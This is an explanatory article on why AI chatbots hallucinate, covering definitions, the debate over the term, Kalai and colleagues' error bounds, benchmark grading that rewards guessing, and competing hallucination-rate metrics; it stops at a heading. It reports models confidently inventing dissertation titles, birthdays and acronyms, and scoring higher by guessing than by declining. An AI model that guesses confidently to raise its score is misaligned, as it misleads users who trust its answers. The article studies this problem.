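# Hallucination in AI chatbots: why answers go wrong and how much depends on the question

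## What counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On 9 May 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of the dissertation of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper and so knew the answer. All three gave a wrong title. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007.

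All three titles and years are wrong (Kalai finished in 2001). But each title is plausible for a computer science thesis, and a reader who saw only one answer would have had little reason to check it.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. For example, if the text so far is "Adam Kalai's dissertation is entitled", the model will probably produce the real title if it has retained it from training, but otherwise the same steps can still produce something that looks like a title.

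The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts the datasets behind several small open models at 2 to 15 trillion tokens. All of Wikipedia has about 6.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of the smallest of those datasets, and nobody can check the quality of the rest piece by piece. Training produces a large set of adjusted numbers, and Brunello points out that finding out which facts they hold requires asking the model questions and checking the answers by hand.

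Post-training then adjusts the text predictor to give useful answers. The usual methods, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. The model's built-in knowledge is limited to what was in its training data.

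A chatbot's model receives more than the user's question. The operator (the company or body that builds the chatbot on a model and offers it to users) first adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about, for example, tone or subjects to avoid. The user's question follows, along with any earlier conversation. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents and pastes what it finds into the same text. The model writes its answer as a continuation of all this text. In the dissertation case, none of the models searched the web, so each had to rely on what it had retained from training.

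### Hallucination and its neighbors

The word "plausible" in the definition excludes gibberish and errors of form. Kalai and colleagues list the misspelling "Greatings" among the errors a model could make, but they reserve "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods. The phrase "presents as fact" excludes answers that admit doubt. If ChatGPT had replied that it did not know the title, its answer would have been unhelpful but not a hallucination. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), also excludes vague or incomplete answers, such as replying "The capital of a European country" when asked for the capital of France, or giving only two of the four steps for replacing a flat tire. These answers don't give users what they need, but they contain nothing false.

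A factual error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was in fact Dulce of Barcelona. An unfaithful answer conflicts with the question or with documents given to the model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical news article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations, and a model's summary stating that revenue exceeded them.

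An answer can be both false and unfaithful to its source. In Brunello's example, a model reads that the Eiffel Tower is 330 meters (1,083 feet) tall and then answers that it is 1,083 meters tall. An answer can also be unfaithful but true. *HalluLens*, a hallucination test developed at Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the model gives the true location, Paris, instead of the one in the document. How much this matters depends on what the chatbot is for. A lawyer who asks about the terms of a contract wants the terms as written, including any mistakes.

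Researchers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but the meanings of these terms have shifted. Originally, both were judged against a source text. In Brunello's example, the source is a sentence to the effect that apples can be green, yellow or red. "The apples could only be blue" is intrinsic because it contradicts the source. "All apples are delicious!" is extrinsic because the source neither supports nor refutes it. An extrinsic statement in this sense may be true. Bang and colleagues keep "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input but redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict either the training data or external reality. Their intrinsic example is the question of how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. One DeepSeek model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the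 correct answer, 1, can be found by counting the letters in the question.

Inventing something also differs from being out of date. Bang and colleagues ask about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model fabricates an answer praising its unique collections. They also ask when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021, although Paris has hosted since. Bang and colleagues call the Tokyo answer a factual error but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also defines hallucination by the training data, so even a correct fact can count as a "finetuning hallucination" if the model learned it in pretraining and the later fine-tuning data do not contain it.

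This kind of definition suits researchers who control a model's training data. It suits operators much less, because most of them cannot inspect that data, and the user who is told "Tokyo" is misled either way. For practical purposes, the outdated answer is also a hallucination. The two errors still need different repairs. A newer document would correct the Tokyo answer, but no document will ever describe Storyhouse, so the model can only decline to answer or point out that it has no information about such a shop.

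False statements are not a fault when the user has asked for fiction. Someone who wants a short story set in a bookstore called Storyhouse should get invented details, such as the store's unique collections. Cases between fact and fiction are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues give a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask it where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark this wrong because it departs from the passage, while one who works on general questions might mark it right.

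Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should call an answer a hallucination before specifying what counts as true (the "reference world"), how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Once these are specified, the answer can be split into separate claims and each claim checked. For a question x and a claim c, let T(x, c) be true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. Claims of unknown status do not count. Zhang and colleagues instead treat all unverifiable content as hallucination, though they grant that this is open to dispute.

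Liu and colleagues' test for hallucination is more useful than their theory of it. They hold that a hallucination reflects a wrong internal picture of the world. On this view, a model that is uncertain but answers confidently because training rewarded confidence has made a different kind of error. But their test checks only the claims in the answer, which look the same whether the model guessed or held a mistaken belief. Kalai and colleagues treat guessing when uncertain as the central case of hallucination, for statistical reasons that concern its causes.

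### The dispute over the word

The term comes from machine translation, where researchers used it for output that was fluent in the target language but detached from the source sentence. Many people dislike it. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception-like experience without an external stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal *NEJM AI*, objects that the word wrongly places the error in perception. He recommends "confabulation", which clinicians use for false accounts that fill gaps in a patient's memory without any intent to deceive. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) also argues for "confabulation", partly because calling these errors hallucinations stigmatizes people who do have hallucinations.

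The US standards body NIST has made "confabulation" its official term. A footnote in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. The same complaint seems to apply to "confabulation", which is a symptom in human patients.

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) reviews alternatives to the term "hallucination". Some writers prefer "error" because "hallucination" makes a fault sound like an amusing quirk. Others prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan reply that "bullshit" is also a metaphor taken from human conduct, and that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are better metaphors. *Machine Mirages* (2025) objects to using a single word because it lumps together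 different mistakes, such as inventing a source and crediting correct information to the wrong source.

The complaint in *Machine Mirages* matters most to someone who has to check answers. Searching for a cited source will expose one that was invented, but if the source is real and misattributed, the checker has to read it to find the error. Replacing the word "hallucination" does not help with this. NIST's "confabulation" is just as broad, covering false content, departures from the prompt and self-contradiction. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" much more narrowly, for confident errors that persist however the question is phrased. Liu and colleagues think banning or replacing "hallucination" is now unrealistic, and they are probably right.

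### One name, several measurements

Researchers also define the term differently. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all about text and with "hallucination" in the title. By their count, 35% of the papers define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error regardless of confidence, 21% as output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

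Whether a model appears to improve can depend on which responses a study counts as hallucinations. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 wrongly with confidence, and replies "I don't know" to 15. A study that counts only confident errors reports a rate of 25%, while one that counts every response other than the right answer reports 40%. If developers then retrain the model to guess on those 15 questions and it gets 3 of them right, both studies report 37%, which is an increase in the first study and a decrease in the second.

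Kim and colleagues argue for the strict definition, under which a hallucination is a wrong answer that expresses no uncertainty. Researchers seem to agree in principle. Of 24 first authors who replied to a survey, 23 thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, though only 4 reported doing so in their own work. Kim and colleagues also tested seven hallucination detectors that rely on estimates of uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score is supposed to indicate a hallucination, the detectors' average score was 0.61 for questions on which the model expressed doubt, and 0.54 and 0.43 for two classes of confident error. The detectors therefore gave the highest scores to responses that are not hallucinations under the strict definition. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from two small models and the scores varied between detectors by more than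 these gaps.

The audit lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although the paper explicitly excludes factual errors that agree with the training data, such as the Tokyo answer. Other papers may also be misclassified, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The main finding still holds because it depends only on the papers disagreeing. A claim that a product "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its makers counted.

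### Where an error can come from

Some surveys sort hallucinations by the technical stage at which they arise. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for instance, divides the causes among data, training and the moment of answering. For someone who runs a chatbot, the more immediate question is whether the user, the maker of the model or the operator could have prevented the error.

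A user-induced error disappears when the user states the same request completely and correctly. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who writes that Freedonia is on the east coast, north of New York, and asks for its capital. The model answers "Freedstadt". Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film, and the user supplied the false location.

An error that comes from the model remains even when the question is complete and correct. Three models got the question about Kalai's dissertation wrong, even though it named the person and the document, contained nothing untrue and had one right answer.

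An operator-induced error comes from a fault in the system around the model, such as a bad instruction, a failed upload or a wrong document. Suppose a visitor asks a library's chatbot for the opening hours, and it accurately repeats last year's hours from an outdated document. The error comes from the library's files, not from the visitor's question or the model.

Real cases are often less clear-cut. A better model might have told the user that Freedonia does not exist. Assigning an error to a particular cause with any confidence requires a test that changes one part of the exchange and keeps the rest fixed.

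## Why language models state falsehoods

On 11 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The question was complete and correct and didn't require an answer, so the error came from the model.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. They support the first claim with a mathematical proof. The second is an argument about incentives, and the evidence for it is less direct.

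### Producing answers and judging them

The proof links producing an answer to judging whether a proposed answer is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. A model that reliably produces valid answers must give them higher probabilities than invalid ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. If nothing in the training data separates valid from invalid answers, the model will therefore produce errors.

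The proof concerns a base model, which has gone through pretraining but not post-training. It assumes, in the model's favor, that the training data contain no errors, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. The Is-It-Valid test consists of question-answer pairs. Half of the pairs follow the same distribution as the training data, so their answers are valid. Each of the others combines a question with an answer picked at random from all the plausible wrong answers to it.

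The base model assigns a probability to every answer, which turns it into a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. If the probability is above a threshold, the classifier labels the answer valid, and otherwise invalid. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers (for the question that has the fewest). A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold for birthdays is 1/364. The theorem is then:

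err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

- err is the share of the base model's answers that are wrong, when questions come up as often as they do in training.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the classifier labels wrongly.
- c is a question, V_c is the set of valid answers to it, and E_c is the set of plausible wrong answers. The bars count the members of a set, so max|V_c| is the largest number of valid answers that any question has, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong ones.
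- δ (delta) measures a mismatch between the model and its training data. Take all the answers that the model rates above the threshold. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability they have in the training data.

Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier labels them all invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. There are two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 0.997.

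The factor of 2 comes from the equal split between valid and wrong answers in the test. Suppose the classifier rejects valid answers that have a total probability of 0.4 in the training data. These answers make up 0.2 of the test. A base model that matches its training data also puts about 0.4 of its probability on answers the classifier rejects. Nearly all of that 0.4 goes to wrong answers, because there are few valid answers and each rejected one has a low probability. The misclassification rate is therefore 0.2, while the error rate is about 0.4. The effect is similar when the classifier accepts a wrong answer. The model produces that answer more than 1/364 of the time, but the answer makes up at most half of 1/364 of the test.

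The bound is weak if δ is large, so the argument depends on δ being small after pretraining. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If a model gave its high-rated answers too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training would tend to make that change. Kalai and colleagues also point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities agreed well with how often it was right after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning.

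### Facts that appear only once

A classifier can learn to spot misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary, meaning that each question has one right answer and no other fact helps to predict it. For arbitrary facts, they replace err_iiv with the singleton rate, which one could calculate from the training data. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

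The errors fall on facts that the model has never seen. The proof allows the model to memorize every singleton (a fact that appears only once in the training data), and the singletons provide an estimate of how common unseen facts are. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once, then roughly a fifth of further mentions will probably concern people who have not come up at all.

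With sr for the singleton rate, the bound for arbitrary facts is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The floor holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term allows for chance in the sample, and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if 20 million of 100 million training examples are singletons, the singleton rate is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is about 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. If δ = 0, the floor is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, so at least about 18% of this base model's answers about birthdays will be wrong.

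The floor is close to the best error rate that a calibrated model can achieve. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorizes everything it has seen. On unseen questions, it answers "I don't know" at the rate found in the training data and otherwise picks evenly among the possible answers. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The floor is of little use for small datasets, however. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.90, so subtracting it from a singleton rate of 0.20 puts the floor below zero.

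*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an earlier version of the result, without questions or "I don't know" answers. The version that includes them shows that a base model would not learn to decline at the right moments just from error-free training data with plenty of "I don't know" in it. Such a model learns how often people decline in the data, which differs from learning when it lacks a fact itself.

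*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose from near zero, roughly in a straight line, as the share of facts seen only once increased. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases and helped most where many facts appeared only once. Both findings fit the theory, but the dataset of about 5,000 examples was far smaller than those used to train commercial chatbots.

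The singleton rate also fits some familiar experience. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and capitals appear many times in training data, whereas a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. Invented references to books and articles fit less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that publications usually turn up in several places, such as personal web pages, CVs and the reference lists of other articles. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum for errors, but it means that something else causes many of them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database would.

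### Errors with other causes

A model can fail at a task even when no information is missing, as the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK show. Chatbots from Meta and Anthropic also got the count wrong, with answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right count. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, their answers differed because of how each model handles the task.

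They give an older example that is simple enough to calculate. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind", but the last two words are "out of" in both cases. A trigram model must treat the sentences alike, so it will be wrong at least half the time if both come up equally often. To do better, a model would have to take in more of the sentence, since more training data would not help.

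Errors in the training data are another cause, since a base model can repeat them. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Models can also make errors on questions unlike those in their training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training data and which some models may answer incorrectly.

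Some questions have answers that are too hard to compute. If someone asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, no practical amount of computation will find the answer. A calibrated model that attempts the decryption will almost always be wrong. The only good response is "I don't know", and the model has to recognize such requests to give it.

These causes matter to an operator because they need different fixes. A web search can find a person's birthday, but Kalai and colleagues note that it may not help a model count letters.

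### Why post-training leaves errors in place

Everything so far concerns base models, which hardly anyone uses directly. Post-training should teach a model to stop stating falsehoods confidently, and several methods do make this less common, but finished chatbots still make things up. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

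Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements, while a model that always declined would score zero and make none.

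Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and which version to release. So a new technique that reduces hallucination may look worse than the old one if it also lowers the number of right answers.

To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) taken from prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software faults; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

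The exception is WildBench, which uses conversations with real users and grades answers on a ten-point scale. Even so, an answer that does not help the user earns 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations earns 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented reply. Some tests do reward declining to answer. One test of social bias gives only the religions of two people who fled and asks which of them probably planted a bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But such tests get much less attention than the ones that produce the headline scores.

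In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, to show what accuracy scores can leave out.

| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, o4-mini is two points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If models lost a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

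The comparison involves two different models, so by itself it can't separate what a model has retained from its readiness to guess. A later experiment by Kalai and colleagues comes closer. They ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, first with the plain questions and then with an added statement that wrong answers carried no penalty and it should make its best guess. Wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% and right answers from 16.0% to 21.8%, while non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. On balance, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. With the added statement, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right.

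The number of falsehoods a model produces depends heavily on when it declines to answer, and an instruction can change when it does so. The experiment doesn't establish that leaderboards taught earlier models to guess. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strongest version of that claim, because OpenAI produced a model that often declines while most prominent benchmarks gave it no credit for doing so. Benchmarks do create an incentive to guess, but developers can resist it. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for an error in the question, so that declining no longer puts a careful model at a disadvantage.

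### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that language models commonly give every possible text some probability, however small, so there is always some chance of a false one. In that sense, the frequent claim by researchers and journalists that language models will always hallucinate is trivially true, but what matters to users is how often they do.

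Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for arithmetic, such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorem doesn't force a model that declines to answer to hallucinate, because such a model has a large δ. In the earlier example of a person whose birthday the model has never seen, suppose the model always answers "I don't know" where the training data would give a date. It puts all its probability on an answer that has none in the data, so δ is 1. The bound becomes 1 − 0.0055 − 1, which is below zero and rules out nothing. In this theory, "calibrated" means that a model matches its training text, so the claim that calibrated models must hallucinate applies only in that sense.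 More commonly, a model is called calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, and by that definition the model that declines is better calibrated than one that picks a date at random.

But a database with a calculator can do little of what a chatbot does, so operators need to know how much a general model has to give up to avoid falsehoods. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves a result that bears on this. It sets aside the problem of unseen facts by treating every statement that was not in the training data as a non-fact, so the model only has to recognize the facts it has seen and reject everything else. The model has perfect data and the best possible training, and it is allowed to decline, but its memory is limited.

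For each statement, the model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is one of its facts. The penalty is −ln x for a fact that receives confidence x, and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to all the facts, and giving each non-fact either zero confidence or the same high confidence as a fact. Forgetting some facts, or giving middling confidence to many statements, is not optimal. The non-facts with high confidence are hallucinations, and they can't be distinguished from facts by the model's confidence.

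The general formula gives the memory needed per fact as the divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of non-facts, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a system that accepts every true fact and a share ε of the non-facts, this simplifies to log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set, works this way. If ε is 1%, the system needs about 6.6 bits per fact, and if ε is 0.1%, about 10 bits. Halving the false acceptances always takes one more bit per fact, and no finite number of bits brings them to zero. At a rate of 1%, the system would accept three or four wrong birthdays per person as readily as the true one.

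At ten bits per fact, a hundred million facts would need only about 125 megabytes, which is little for a model with billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Guo and Li argue, however, that the memory available for any one kind of random fact may be far smaller than the model's size suggests. Training discourages pure memorization, and grammar and reasoning take up memory that could otherwise store facts, while improving predictions more. This is plausible, but without an estimate of the memory that a particular chatbot devotes to, say, birthdays, the theorem doesn't give that chatbot's hallucination rate.

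In experiments, Guo and Li trained small models from scratch on random strings and fine-tuned larger pretrained ones on invented identifiers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. As predicted, the models tended to give some non-facts high confidence.

The two positions are compatible. Kalai and colleagues are right that a model can always avoid a falsehood by declining to answer. Guo and Li add that recognizing when to decline also takes memory. If a model's memory is fixed, accepting fewer falsehoods means it must use less of that memory for facts, and it will decline more questions that it could have answered. Adjusting the threshold afterward reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

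This also qualifies an argument in the OpenAI post. Kalai and colleagues write that it may be easier for a small model to recognize its limits, because a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori. This works less well for a single birthday among millions, which is harder to identify than a whole language. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong for language models in general, but it seems about right for a chatbot that answers obscure factual questions from memory and seldom declines. As Guo and Li note, the situation changes when a model can use outside documents, because it no longer has to store the facts itself.

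### When the model has the fact and still gets it wrong

A model can also retain a fact and fail to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, they produced a short biography that broadly fitted both people but included one fact that ruled one of them out, and the model had to choose the right scientist. They also checked, in separate questions, whether the model could supply the relevant facts about each scientist.

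They put 2,925 of these questions to eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, with web search turned off. When the questions identified the candidates by name only, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Random choice between two candidates would be wrong half the time, so the worst result is not far from guessing. Many errors remained even when the model had answered the separate factual questions correctly.

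Their explanation is that a common association can override a rarer one that the question requires. When asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, a model may still answer Einstein because so much of its training text connects him with relativity. A second test used 500 everyday choices. An example of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because text about short distances usually does, even though the car has to be there for the wash. Gemini made 18 mistakes (3.6%), GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182 (36.4%).

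Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that, roughly, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one depend on how often each association appeared in pretraining. If the misleading association appeared nine times as often, and each association leads to its own answer with equal confidence, the wrong answer is favored nine to one. But the proof assumes that the rest of the question does not shift the balance between the two answers, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues present this as a simplification and add that a model may avoid the error if it has seen both cues together in training and learned which one matters. The experiments are stronger than the theorem because they show that missing knowledge can't account for all the errors.

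What happens inside the model is harder to establish. Hu and colleagues observed answers, and they describe their account of competing paths as an interpretation, not a record of the model's internal steps. There is some evidence that models contain information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, helped to predict whether the answer would be correct. A model can therefore give a confident wrong answer even when its activations indicate that the answer may be wrong. Whether this information affects the answer depends partly on post-training, and right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to use it.

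### Whether reasoning models err less

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. This helps with tasks where the steps can produce the answer, as in DeepSeek-R1's letter count. It should help much less with a birthday the model has not retained, because no chain of steps leads to the date. OpenAI's post says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, but gives no separate figures for GPT-5 with and without reasoning.

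In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four reasoning models on SimpleQA. They published each model's accuracy and a score that subtracts a point for every wrong answer. The difference between the two is the error rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
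| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have similar error rates for different reasons. Gemini attempted nearly every question and answered most of them correctly. Claude declined a third of the questions and got almost half of the rest wrong. The table is not a controlled ranking, because the researchers used default settings and did not equalize costs. SimpleQA's questions are also much more obscure than most questions people ask chatbots.

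The smaller reasoning models vary even more. In the same series of tests, with no instruction about guessing, o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini 20.8%. Whether a model reasons is therefore a poor guide to how often it will be wrong on obscure facts. Which facts it has retained and how readily it declines to answer matter more. All four models in the table were also too willing to answer. Even when the question stated that a wrong answer would lose three times as many points as a right answer earned, each model scored worse than if it had declined every question.

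## Measuring how often a chatbot is wrong

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a "hallucination rate" of 91% on a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Yet according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, it was also the most accurate model in the tests. The rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including any it declined to answer, rather than among all questions. A model that gets half of all questions right and has a rate of 91% therefore answers about 45% of all questions wrongly.

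So a hallucination rate has no meaning until its denominator is known, and different tests use different ones.

### Several rates from the same answers

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly, 4 partially and 16 wrongly, and it declines the other 20. The usual measures would then be as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all questions | 60% |
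| Coverage | attempted / all questions | 80% |
| Wrong answers overall | wrong / all questions | 16% |
| Selective risk | wrong / attempted | 20% |
| Hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience | wrong / (wrong + partial + declined) | 40% |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions | 44 |

The same 16 false answers can therefore be reported as 16%, 20% or 40%. An operator who wants to know how many users will leave with false information needs the 16%. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the 20%, which is the selective risk. The 40% is how often the chatbot gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one, which helps predict how it will behave on harder questions.

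Each measure can mislead on its own. Accuracy rewards guessing. A chatbot can lower its selective risk by attempting only the easiest questions and reach a hallucination rate of zero by declining everything, so both figures should be reported with coverage or accuracy. The net score is harder to exploit, but it assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good.

Leaderboard readers can calculate the share of all questions a chatbot answers wrongly as H × (1 − A), where A is its accuracy and H is its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. In the example, that is 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%.

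### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the 91% figure, tests what models can recall without web search or documents. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were too easy, had more than one answer or depended on a particular text. For example, it revised a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, since a person can know Python very well without knowing that.

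Before each question, the model is given an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades the answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried.

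The questions are meant to require expert knowledge, and the agent tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. The error rates are therefore much higher than an operator should expect on everyday questions. However, the instruction to answer only when confident tends to lower the error rates. As the GPT-5-mini experiment showed, a model may guess far more often under a different instruction, so a chatbot whose system prompt pushes it to always be helpful could do worse than its model's score suggests.

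When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

### The December 2026 leaderboard

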